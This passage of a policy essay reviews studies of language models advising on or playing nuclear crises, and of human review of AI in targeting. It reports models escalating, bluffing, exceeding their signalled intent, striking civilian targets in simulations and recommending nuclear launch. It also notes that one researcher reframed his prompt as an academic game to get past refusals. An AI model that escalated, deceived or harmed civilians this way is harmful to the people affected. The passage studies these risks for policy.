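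The stories only partly determined what the models did. In one game where an attack was expected, Claude noted that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate, opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, and eventually won. Given the same story, Gemini started a full strategic war within four turns. Since the instructions were the same, the difference came from the models or from how each game unfolded.

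### Earlier experiments with models and people

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which one language model ran all eight of a set of invented countries. The study tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, and each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began peacefully.

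All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the simulation began peacefully. They tended to build up arms against one another and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues warned that their instructions had probably affected the models' behaviour, so the results were specific to that set-up.

An experiment like this needs human players to show whether a model is more warlike than the people it would advise. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 people who had backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence and academic work on security, divided into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a simulated crisis with China in the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime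 militia, and the teams had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the same crisis 80 times, with the model writing a whole team's discussion.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the newer models resembled people less. The models were more cautious than people in some respects and more aggressive in others. All three were more likely to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. Payne describes the models in this experiment as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues wrote only that the models "can be more aggressive", which fits their mixed results better.

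The models also responded oddly to instructions. GPT-3.5 became *more* likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis, possibly because avoiding escalation came last. Describing the imaginary advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The advisers' discussions were also unrealistically polite, with none of the argument a president might want from them.

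Nuclear strikes were rare in Rivera's simulations and near-universal in Payne's, but the experiments differ too much to show that newer models are more dangerous. Payne's games began in a confrontation between two nuclear powers and rewarded escalation, whereas Rivera's countries could spend 14 turns negotiating trade. Payne's newer models clearly played better. They tracked whether an opponent's threats were credible, and they bluffed, but their better strategic reasoning did not make them more willing to compromise. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had signalled 84 per cent of the time, but at the highest levels it went further than its signal in 60 per cent of cases.

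### Civilian harm as a crisis goes on

A model that advises on strategy may also recommend targets, so it matters whether its recommendations comply with the laws of war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in 90 simulated conflicts across three regions. International humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish between military and civilian targets. All three models violated this rule, at rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent.

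LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, nearly four times Gemini-2.5's 0.90. Drinkall concludes that when a military picks a model, it also decides how much legal and moral risk to accept. He did not test systems that suppliers had adapted for military use and does not claim that his results predict their behaviour.

The models also accepted more harm as a conflict continued. Drinkall's average score for simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A defence ministry that tested a model on only a single question, or only on the first day of a simulated crisis, could miss this rise.

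### When the model advises instead of leading

Most of these experiments had the model make the decisions. Two studies from August 2026 had newer models give recommendations instead, which is closer to how a government would use them.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Half concerned escalation in a crisis. In these, the model had to recommend one of five options to a real nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The other scenarios covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers changed the state and added sentences to turn the scenarios into 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to every model five times. Some of the researchers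 work for Scale AI, a military supplier with an interest in the subject, but they have published the prompts and answers for others to check.

The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of their answers on escalation, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of answers and nuclear use in 1.9 per cent, the highest rates of any model for both.

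The models' advice depended on which state they advised. Across all the models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. This is not necessarily a fault, since nuclear states have different policies, and a quarter of the answers the researchers reviewed for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Wording had a smaller effect. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

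Asking the same question again often changed the answer. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The minister's page would normally show the result of one run. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five in a particular crisis. Staff who ask once have an 80 per cent chance of seeing no such recommendation and may conclude that the model is restrained. If they ask five times, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

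In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a much starker choice. They advised an invented country in the last round of a game. The country had nuclear weapons ready to fire, its opponent had none, and a launch would win at once with no possibility of retaliation. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality, and they told the model that its leaders expected it to win. Touchent presented the scenario as an academic game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike.

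Touchent ran each version 30 times. When the country was already winning easily and had no need to launch, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in every English run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. The language of the prompt affected some models' recommendations. When the prompt was in Japanese, Sonnet never recommended a launch in this scenario, and its explanations more often mentioned the moral consequences. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in at least 93 per cent of runs in each of the four languages Touchent tried.

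Sonnet's launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent when Touchent told it to write out all its analysis in English, although the prompt was already in English. When he told it to analyse the same English prompt in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. A staff officer could easily add a similar instruction to make the advice more thorough, without realising that it might affect the recommendation.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, and its results show how much depends on the test:

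| Experiment | GPT-5.2's role | What the rules rewarded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a real state | Nothing; there was no score | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |
| Payne | Leader of an invented state | Gaining territory | Crossed the tactical threshold in 64% of appearances; never deliberately chose full strategic war |
| Touchent | Adviser to an invented state | Launching, which won at no risk | Recommended launch in 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

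The three figures measure different things, but a campaigner arguing that GPT-5.2 was reckless and a supplier arguing that it was safe could each cite a real experiment.

### The case against reading much into war games

Critics have good reasons to be cautious, since the leaders and most of the countries are invented, the rules may reward escalation, and Payne says that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions on every point. He also says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of those decisions.

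The objection about sample size is the easiest to address, because Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers and still found large differences between models. But a larger sample doesn't make the scenarios more realistic. The multiple-choice format left out options such as asking for more information or consulting an ally, which a sensible adviser might recommend first. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

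Panda and Reddie (2026), who both study wargames, raise a more basic objection in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that the purpose of a wargame is to learn how people think under pressure. When models play each other, researchers learn about models, so they learn little about how a nuclear crisis between human leaders would unfold.

Panda and Reddie suggest that models may escalate because of the texts they are trained on. The best-known books on nuclear strategy concern threats and resolve, and much less has been written about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would learn the threats but not the doubts. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible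 explanation and have not tested it.

Their objection is convincing when these games are used to predict a war between human leaders. It is much weaker when the games are used to judge AI advice, because a government deciding whether to consult a model needs to know how the model behaves. If their explanation is right, the government has another reason to worry, because the model that drafts options for a minister was trained on the same one-sided texts as the model that plays a president.

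Panda and Reddie would use language models in a supporting role, to write scenarios, analyse players' discussions and help human players think through what an adversary might do, which is a kind of strategic advice. The models in Lamparth's study behaved much the same whether they were playing pacifists or sociopaths, so an officer who asks a model to imitate a cautious rival general may get the model's usual behaviour instead. Newer models may be better at imitating others, but the officer would need to test them first.

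In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay makes a stronger case for using language models. He accepts that they often use nuclear weapons in abstract games but thinks this reveals little about real escalation. He gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then runs detailed scenarios hundreds of times, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. He aims to map the ways a crisis could develop, without predicting which one will happen.

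In Keay's simulations, a state usually first uses nuclear weapons when it is about to lose a regional war, before its own survival is at stake. The strikes are mostly limited, and the wars tend to end in stalemate or bargaining. He gives no figures. He says exercises with human players led him to similar conclusions, which is encouraging, but he had also drawn on such exercises when he designed the simulations, so some of the agreement may come from the design.

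Keay argues that refusing to use AI carries its own risk, because leaders would have to rely on fewer scenarios and a handful of historical crises. That is a fair argument for using models to find possibilities that staff have overlooked, since an analyst can judge whether an unexpected route to war is plausible without knowing how the model produced it. The argument is weaker for using models to estimate how likely each outcome is. If 300 of 500 simulated wars end in stalemate, the 60 per cent describes how one model behaves under one set of instructions, not how real leaders would behave.

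### From a simulated strike to the risk of war

To estimate the risk that AI advice will start a war, a government would need to know how often the model wrongly recommends force in real crises and how often such a recommendation changes a leader's decision. Simulations provide some evidence on the first question but almost none on the second, because they have no human leader to advise. As a hypothetical example, if the model is wrong in somewhere between 2 and 90 per cent of crises, and its advice changes the decision in between 1 and 20 per cent of those, the chance that it causes a mistaken use of force in any one crisis is between 0.02 and 18 per cent. An estimate that uncertain can't justify either adopting or rejecting a moratorium.

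The experiments give better evidence that the advice can change for reasons unrelated to the crisis. A ministry that changes supplier, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic, may get a model that is more likely to recommend threats. Using another language, adding a deadline or running the model again can also change the recommendation. The invented defence minister asked about an attack "within ten days". If her staff passed that phrase to the planning program, they might have given it the kind of deadline that preceded GPT-5.2's simulated nuclear strikes.

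Human advisers are inconsistent too, and people also respond to deadlines. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' and recommend collecting some. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people, but in only one crisis and using models that suppliers have since replaced. These experiments can show that a model's advice is unstable, but not that it is worse than the advice ministers already get. Testing that would require giving current models and experienced officials the same crises, with the same deadlines and more than one attempt each.

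## Is a human decision-maker a sufficient check?

Many defenders of military AI see no need for a pause, because the software only advises and a named person decides. A defence minister, for example, is free to ignore the advice. If she accepts it and starts a needless war, parliament can question her, voters can remove her government, and her state may have to answer for a breach of international law. These checks remain even if nobody can explain the model.

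A leader also has a reason to be careful that a model lacks. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, expects that leaders who adopted a machine's recommendation for a war that failed would face consequences, from censure to removal from office. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a paper from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, calls much of the ethical anxiety about military AI "misplaced". The argument that accountability makes leaders careful is most persuasive when a minister has a week to decide, reports from several agencies and a foreign secretary who disagrees with her. She may then have little need for the model. But the same paper warns that fear of faster rivals could lead armed forces to field systems before they understand the systems' limits, and a minister under that pressure may lack both the time and the other reports.

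### Blame afterwards and checks beforehand

The argument assumes both that somebody will be answerable for a bad decision and that this person can catch a mistake in the advice before acting on it. The first can be true when the second is false. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 2 per cent, but a minister's briefing lists it as 14 per cent. Fear of losing her job may make her read the briefing five times, but she needs other evidence to discover that the number is wrong.

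Legal responsibility also has gaps. Deeks describes an exception for a state's honest and reasonable mistakes. For individuals, international criminal law generally requires intent and knowledge, so a leader who sincerely believed a false forecast might not be guilty of a crime. Both defences become stronger the better the advice looked at the time.

Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, goes further. It points out that the laws of armed conflict assume an attacker can state the facts that made a target seem legitimate, and argues that opaque software makes those facts unknowable to commanders, lawyers and courts. This argument applies to an officer who has only the software's output to go on, but not to every officer who uses such software. An officer who looks at a photograph and sees a missile launcher has a factual basis for attacking it, even if she doesn't know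 why the software flagged it.

### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias would make a human check weaker than it looks. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject software's advice even when there is good reason to follow it. A good reviewer has to avoid both. A minister who dismissed every warning would never act on a false one, but would also miss a real attack.

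Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's from features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they made ten identifications, each with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

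People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. However, these figures do not measure error, because switching from a wrong answer to a right one also counts as a change. When the source was thoroughly tested, participants followed the human analyst more often than the AI.

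Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measure error more directly in *What is Human in Judgment*. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To find out how often people followed wrong advice, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

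The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the civilians in 9 per cent. These figures include the rounds, about half of the total, in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. When only rounds with wrong advice were counted, and the results were adjusted for differences such as age and sex, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. The cadets did much better, but roughly one wrong recommendation in twelve still changed their answer, on a task where they could check the advice by eye.

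Cadets also paid attention to testing, changing their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was labelled as thoroughly tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. The civilians made almost no distinction. The cadets' response is sensible if the label is true, but no ministry could establish that for a model that forecasts wars.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and infer that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them readier to accept good advice. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high, because the count seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed. If 236 people each played five easy rounds and received AI advice in four rounds out of nine, they would produce about 524 easy rounds with advice, close to the 516 cadet rounds in the count. A cadet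 who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then be recorded as having rejected good advice.

It isn't clear why the cadets did better than the civilians. They knew more about AI, but across both groups combined, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Military training, selection for West Point or the three years between the surveys may explain the difference. Only 45 per cent of the invited cadets finished the survey, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

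The experiment also tested only what people do with wrong advice, not whether they notice when software fails to warn them. The minister would have trouble noticing a missing warning among the 39,100 items her filter discarded, because she sees no recommendation to question.

Better software may make reviewers less watchful. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. More accurate software can still be worth having. If a hypothetical system is wrong 5 per cent of the time and its users miss one error in five, 1 per cent of its outputs are undetected errors. If its error rate falls to 1 per cent and its users now miss half the errors, only 0.5 per cent are. But a ministry can make this comparison only if it can measure the error rate.

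### What senior officers say they trust

In October 2023 Lushenko surveyed officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose ranks the United States will draw its generals and admirals. They were more senior than West Point cadets, who are years away from advising a president. Each officer read nine descriptions of a military technology that used AI in a large war against an equally powerful enemy. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, precision, degree of human control, effect on casualties and regulation. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

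Officers' average trust was 0.59 for systems with moderate precision and 0.70 for those with the highest precision. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when people kept some control over it or international rules governed it. Lushenko takes these results as evidence that military personnel do not defer to machines uncritically.

The officers' survey answers are better evidence of what they value than of how they would behave. People can prefer human control in a survey and still accept a computer's output in a crisis. The survey also doesn't closely match the "strategic-level" decisions it is meant to cover. In its hypothetical scenario, war had already begun and the technologies worked on the ground, in the air or in space, so officers did not say whether they would trust a model that advised a president to start a war.

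Lushenko's summaries differ in tone. In *Trust but verify* (2024), apparently about the same survey, he wrote that service members question the merits of working with machines. In his later brief for Erskine, he wrote that they generally trust AI. Averages of 0.59 to 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is neutral, suggest moderate trust that depends heavily on the system.

### When most alarms are false

Even a careful reviewer can misjudge a warning if she doesn't know how rare real attacks are. In another invented example, a country suffers one real attack in 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Its warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on only 0.1 per cent of other days. Over that period it would raise about ten false alarms and at most one real one, but an officer who knows only those two rates might assume that an alarm is almost certainly right.

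An alarm from the system is real about 9 per cent of the time. Over the 10,000 days, the system can be expected to raise 0.99 real alarms, because it detects the one attack 99 per cent of the time. It will also raise about ten false alarms, because it wrongly signals an attack on 0.1 per cent of the 9,999 quiet days. The share of alarms that are real is therefore 0.99 divided by 10.99. Although the system is very accurate, most of its alarms are false because attacks are so rare.

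Other information can change this result dramatically:

| What the reviewer knows | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One system has raised an alarm on an ordinary day | 9% |
| A second, equally good system agrees, and its errors are independent | 99% |
| A second system agrees, but it repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 16% |
| One system has raised an alarm during a crisis in which one day in 100 brings an attack | 91% |

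A second warning is strong evidence only if it comes from a separate source. To judge that, a minister would have to know whether her summary and her forecast came from the same model or relied on the same filtered reports.

The crisis figure depends on a political judgement, because no sensor can establish that the daily risk of attack has risen to one in 100. If the minister's advisers assume that it has when it is still one in 10,000, they will treat a 9 per cent chance as a 91 per cent one. Her foreign ministry may be better placed to correct this mistake than the engineers who built the warning system.

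Adding a reviewer who catches nine in ten false alarms and wrongly dismisses one real alarm in ten would reduce the number of false alarms that reach the head of government over the 27 years from ten to about one. That is a good reason to employ her, but an alarm she passes on is still slightly more likely to be false than real. If the government attacked every time she passed one on, it would start about one war by mistake over that period.

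### What Stanislav Petrov knew

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, broke protocol by refusing to report the attack as confirmed. According to Arab News, he reasoned that a real American first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches.

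Petrov could judge the alarm without knowing how the software worked because he knew what a real attack should look like, and the alarm did not fit. In the invented example, suppose that one in 100 real attacks would begin with five or fewer missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. Seeing only five missiles would then lower the chance that the alarm was real from 9 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

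Nobody can know whether Petrov prevented a mistaken nuclear strike, because his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond if he had reported an attack. Arab News nevertheless credits him with preventing one, and the case is often cited as proof that a human check works. Petrov thought his superiors would have accepted such a report. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he said. If he was right, the Soviet Union's protection depended on who was on duty, and the officers above him added little to it.

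Errors in AI advice may also be harder for a reviewer to notice. Petrov had reason to doubt a warning of only five missiles, but a wrong forecast of 30 per cent looks much like a correct one. Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs instead of obvious failures. A language model asked to explain its warning could write a convincing account of why an enemy might start with only five missiles, and this might persuade an officer with Petrov's instincts to dismiss his doubts.

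Overruling the computer can also be a mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Their mistake is a reason to use software in such decisions. In 2003, by contrast, accidents involving American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to faults in the automated identification and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. People were present in both cases, so the outcome depended on what they knew and what their organisation had taught them to do.

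### Who checks the targets in Gaza and Iran?

Targeting offers the most public evidence of how human review works in war. In Gaza, Israeli forces have reportedly used several systems that search surveillance and communications data. One, Gospel, helps generate targets, and another, Lavender, searches databases of suspected combatants. According to Arab News, analysts who had produced about 50 targets a year could reportedly produce as many as 100 a day.

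The Israeli outlet +972 reported in April 2024 that officers often gave Lavender's suggestions only a cursory check before approving an attack. The Israeli military rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people whom its forces could attack. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

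Drawing on later reporting by The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. On their reading, the military's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders would accept. If so, commanders made the crucial human judgement before anyone reviewed an individual target. Where commanders accept targets that are 90 per cent certain, and the estimates are accurate, analysts who follow the rules perfectly would still approve ten wrong targets in every hundred, with a named person responsible for each.

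The number of reviewers, the time they spend and the evidence they see matter more than the reported number of targets per day. Ten reviewers working eight hours each could give 100 targets 48 minutes apiece, while a single reviewer would have less than five minutes for each. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, warned the United Nations Secretary-General of "rubber-stamping" in its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. It also pointed out that outsiders know little about how often people reject the systems' recommendations. Even a known rejection rate would be hard to judge without knowing how many recommendations were wrong. Rejecting 5 per cent of targets could be excellent if 5 per cent are wrong, but would be poor if 20 per cent are.

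In the American case, the gain in speed came with a large cut in staff. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps needed only 20 people using the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. Most of the 2,000 probably did work that could be cut without harm, but some handled the evidence and might have noticed that a building on the target list had changed its use.

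During the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on Maven to move information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Admiral Cooper, who promised that humans would always decide what to shoot, also said AI could cut some processes to seconds. Both statements can be true, since a person can make a final decision in seconds, but a promise that humans will decide does not establish how much they can check.

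In the worst known mistake of that war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. As of September 2026, the United States had not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike, according to Arab News. The attack is therefore not evidence that AI chose a school as a target or that AI was uninvolved. An investigator would have to establish who or what proposed the target, how old the data was, what the reviewer saw and whether the weapon hit its intended target.

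The Minab strike shows the limits of Cooper's assurance that people made every final decision. If he was right, a person approved the strike that hit the school, and that approval did not prevent the deaths.

### Why a cabinet is not a targeting cell

Cases like these prompted the campaign to halt AI in targeting, but they are only partly relevant to advice on whether to go to war. A targeting officer may review dozens of similar targets in a shift, and repetition makes people careless. A head of government rarely decides whether to start a war and may have days or weeks to seek other opinions. The estimates of automation bias from seven-second aircraft identifications may therefore overstate the bias in cabinet decisions.

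Other differences make the strategic check weaker. An officer can compare a proposed target with a photograph, but a minister can't check a rival's intentions so directly. Armed forces can also inspect some bombed sites and learn from their errors, whereas a government that attacks first may never find out whether its enemy would have attacked. Advice also passes through several people before it reaches a minister, and each may assume that someone else has checked it.

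This last problem can undo the benefit of having many reviewers. Suppose an analyst, a general and the minister would each catch 60 per cent of serious errors if they examined the evidence themselves. If their checks were independent, only 6.4 per cent of errors would get past all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064). If the general and the minister look only for the analyst's initials, 40 per cent get through, although the page carries the same signatures in both cases.

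Responding to a nuclear warning is the main exception to the slow pace of strategic decisions. A leader may have only minutes to decide, and the evidence may come entirely from sensors and software. Because the aircraft experiments involved time pressure, they are more relevant to this decision than to a debate over whether to invade.

Direct evidence on leaders is missing, partly because prime ministers rarely take part in experiments. Neil Renic of the University of Copenhagen, in a brief for Erskine, suggests using virtual reality to speed up or slow down simulated decisions and find the point at which people lose meaningful control. He counts both the ability to override the machine and the inclination to reason ethically as part of control. Researchers could also plant a false forecast in the simulation and count how many officials catch it at each speed.

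### Does the software make leaders feel less responsible?

Toni Erskine thinks the formal rules about responsibility could survive while the people they apply to stop feeling bound by them. In her own brief, she calls this the risk of "misplaced responsibility". Leaders may come to believe that a tool which appears to reason about war has taken over part of their duty to show restraint. They remain responsible, but the illusion makes them less careful. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, similarly told Arab News that AI will obscure people's feeling of responsibility for mistakes and could make them more willing to use force.

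Erskine also warns of "predicted permissibility", where a model makes a difficult judgement about the right to use force seem to have a single, certain answer. If the minister's forecast rose to 91 per cent, she might feel that the number had settled whether she could lawfully strike first. But she would still have to decide, without help from the forecast, whether a call to the rival's capital could prevent the attack and whether the harm of striking would be out of proportion to the threat.

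Both risks are plausible, but Erskine's conclusion that they would make war seem more permissible depends on a further assumption. A leader who trusts a model too much will also trust its advice to hold back. Misplaced responsibility would favour war only if models tend to recommend force, as some did in simulations, or if leaders consult them mainly to justify a war they already want. The experiments on automation bias don't measure whether people feel less responsible, so they don't test her claim about responsibility.

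To address this, she would teach leaders that the outputs are data-driven guesses, state explicitly that responsibility stays with political and military leaders and the relevant executive and legislative bodies, and build warnings into the software. A warning that a forecast may be wrong can prompt a minister to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show whether that particular forecast is wrong.

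### Putting experts in the loop

Jenny Davis, a sociologist at Vanderbilt University, argues in her brief for Erskine that a human in the loop is not enough and that the human should be an expert in the subject, such as a senior officer or an intelligence specialist. She rejects relying instead on technicians who understand the software but not the war. She would also prohibit full automation of decisions to use force, give the experts basic technical training, and keep training and testing them in their own field.

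Petrov's case supports her, because his knowledge of nuclear strategy made him doubt the alarm. An expert on the rival's army could tell the minister that its annual exercise always includes field hospitals, which would remove the main reason for the forecast. That evidence comes from outside the model, and the minister could not get it by studying the page for longer.

The proposal is less convincing on training. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it most, so a short course might make officials more trusting, and they might need a longer one to become more careful. The study compared people with different levels of existing knowledge, so it cannot show what a course would do. A ministry could find out by testing its staff with deliberately wrong AI advice before and after training.

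Davis also wants experts to be "core decision makers", which fits an intelligence agency better than a democracy, where voters choose leaders who are rarely specialists in missile warning or a rival's army. An expert can catch an error before the advice reaches the minister, but the minister may still overrule the expert, and may be more inclined to do so if a confident forecast supports what she already wants.

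### Using a system that nobody understands

Two philosophical papers from 2026 are more optimistic about opaque systems. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that people can use such systems responsibly if they have good judgement, a well-developed character and a minimum knowledge of what the system does. An experienced officer may see that an attack on a lawful target would be wrong, and no programmer could have listed every fact that might lead her to that view.

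Wood and Rebera accept that a human in the loop may not be an effective safeguard, because the person may understand the system poorly, be unable to follow every step, react too slowly or suffer from automation bias. They also treat judgement as a limited resource that commanders should save for the decisions that need it. On that view, a minister becomes a weaker check after reviewing 30 AI assessments in a day.

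The argument depends on the reviewer having evidence besides the system's output. In the main example, security staff use an opaque system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviews the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. She could catch the mistake without understanding the software because she had the video, and character alone would not have revealed it. A minister with excellent judgement who sees only the model's summary has no equivalent of the video, unless her staff give her the original reports and time to read them.

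Choosing the right people is also difficult. Wood and Rebera want training based on the qualities they value, though they say many of these cannot be quantified. They may be right about the qualities, but a parliament that must decide whether to rely on them would have trouble checking that its generals had enough of them.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that people should begin by treating opaque systems somewhat like working dogs, with the person as a "handler" instead of a user. A handler cannot know what a dog is thinking, but she learns when it is reliable, and she remains clearly responsible for what happens when she uses it. Wood admits that the comparison is imperfect.

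A human decision-maker works well as a check on tasks that people can practise. When a dog signals explosives in a suitcase, its handler can have someone open it, and after hundreds of searches she knows how often the dog is wrong. An analyst could build up similar experience with a model that recognises tanks, but nobody can do so with a model that forecasts wars.

Wood also distinguishes trust in a system's performance from moral trust, and wants people eventually to regard these systems as collaborators instead of tools. Erskine, by contrast, wants designers to avoid giving software human qualities, so that nobody mistakes it for a responsible agent. Her caution is better founded for strategic advice, since a minister who thinks of the model as a colleague may count its forecast as another independent opinion in favour of war. Wood's approach still holds the handler fully responsible,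 but a handler can be fully responsible for relying on a warning without having had any means to check it.

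## Would rules on use protect as well as a pause, at less cost?

If human approval is a weak check, a government can add stronger checks and keep using the AI's advice. It can limit what a model may do, have outsiders test it, or pay a second team to work without it. These measures give up less than a moratorium would, but they protect a leader only if they still work when she has a week, or ten minutes, to decide.

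### What would a pause cost?

The clearest loss would be speed. In the invented example, filtering software cut 40,000 items to 900. At a minute each, all 40,000 would take 667 hours to read, or a working week for about 17 analysts, while the 900 would take 15 hours. A large defence ministry could find 17 analysts for one crisis, but not for every border it watches all year.

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) cites a projection by the consulting firm Deloitte that AI could save an intelligence analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks such as transcription and research. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran and used AI to help plan operations. Such heavy use suggests that officers value AI's speed, but it doesn't show that their decisions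 improved.

As Hughes and colleagues point out, there is good evidence from other fields that statistical tools improve human judgement. Much of it comes from comparing clinicians with simple formulas on repeated cases, where researchers can later count how often each was right, but nobody has such a count for decisions to go to war.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI in early warning could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation *if* it gives leaders more time. A system that raises the alarm five minutes sooner but needs seven minutes of extra checking leaves the leader two minutes less to decide. In a 2024 wargame about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, players did slow down to examine the reasoning behind AI recommendations.

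Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, expects AI to "fail catastrophically" in a nuclear crisis because there have been no nuclear wars for it to learn from (Breaking Defense, 2025). His broader claim that AI can't adapt to anything new now looks wrong, since language models solve many unfamiliar problems, but they still lack real cases of nuclear war to learn from.

*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) reports another claim by supporters, that decision support makes operations more accurate and helps forces obey the laws of war. But a model that helped a general avoid hitting a hospital could still give a minister a bad forecast when the minister is deciding whether to fight at all.

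### Could AI correct a leader's misreading?

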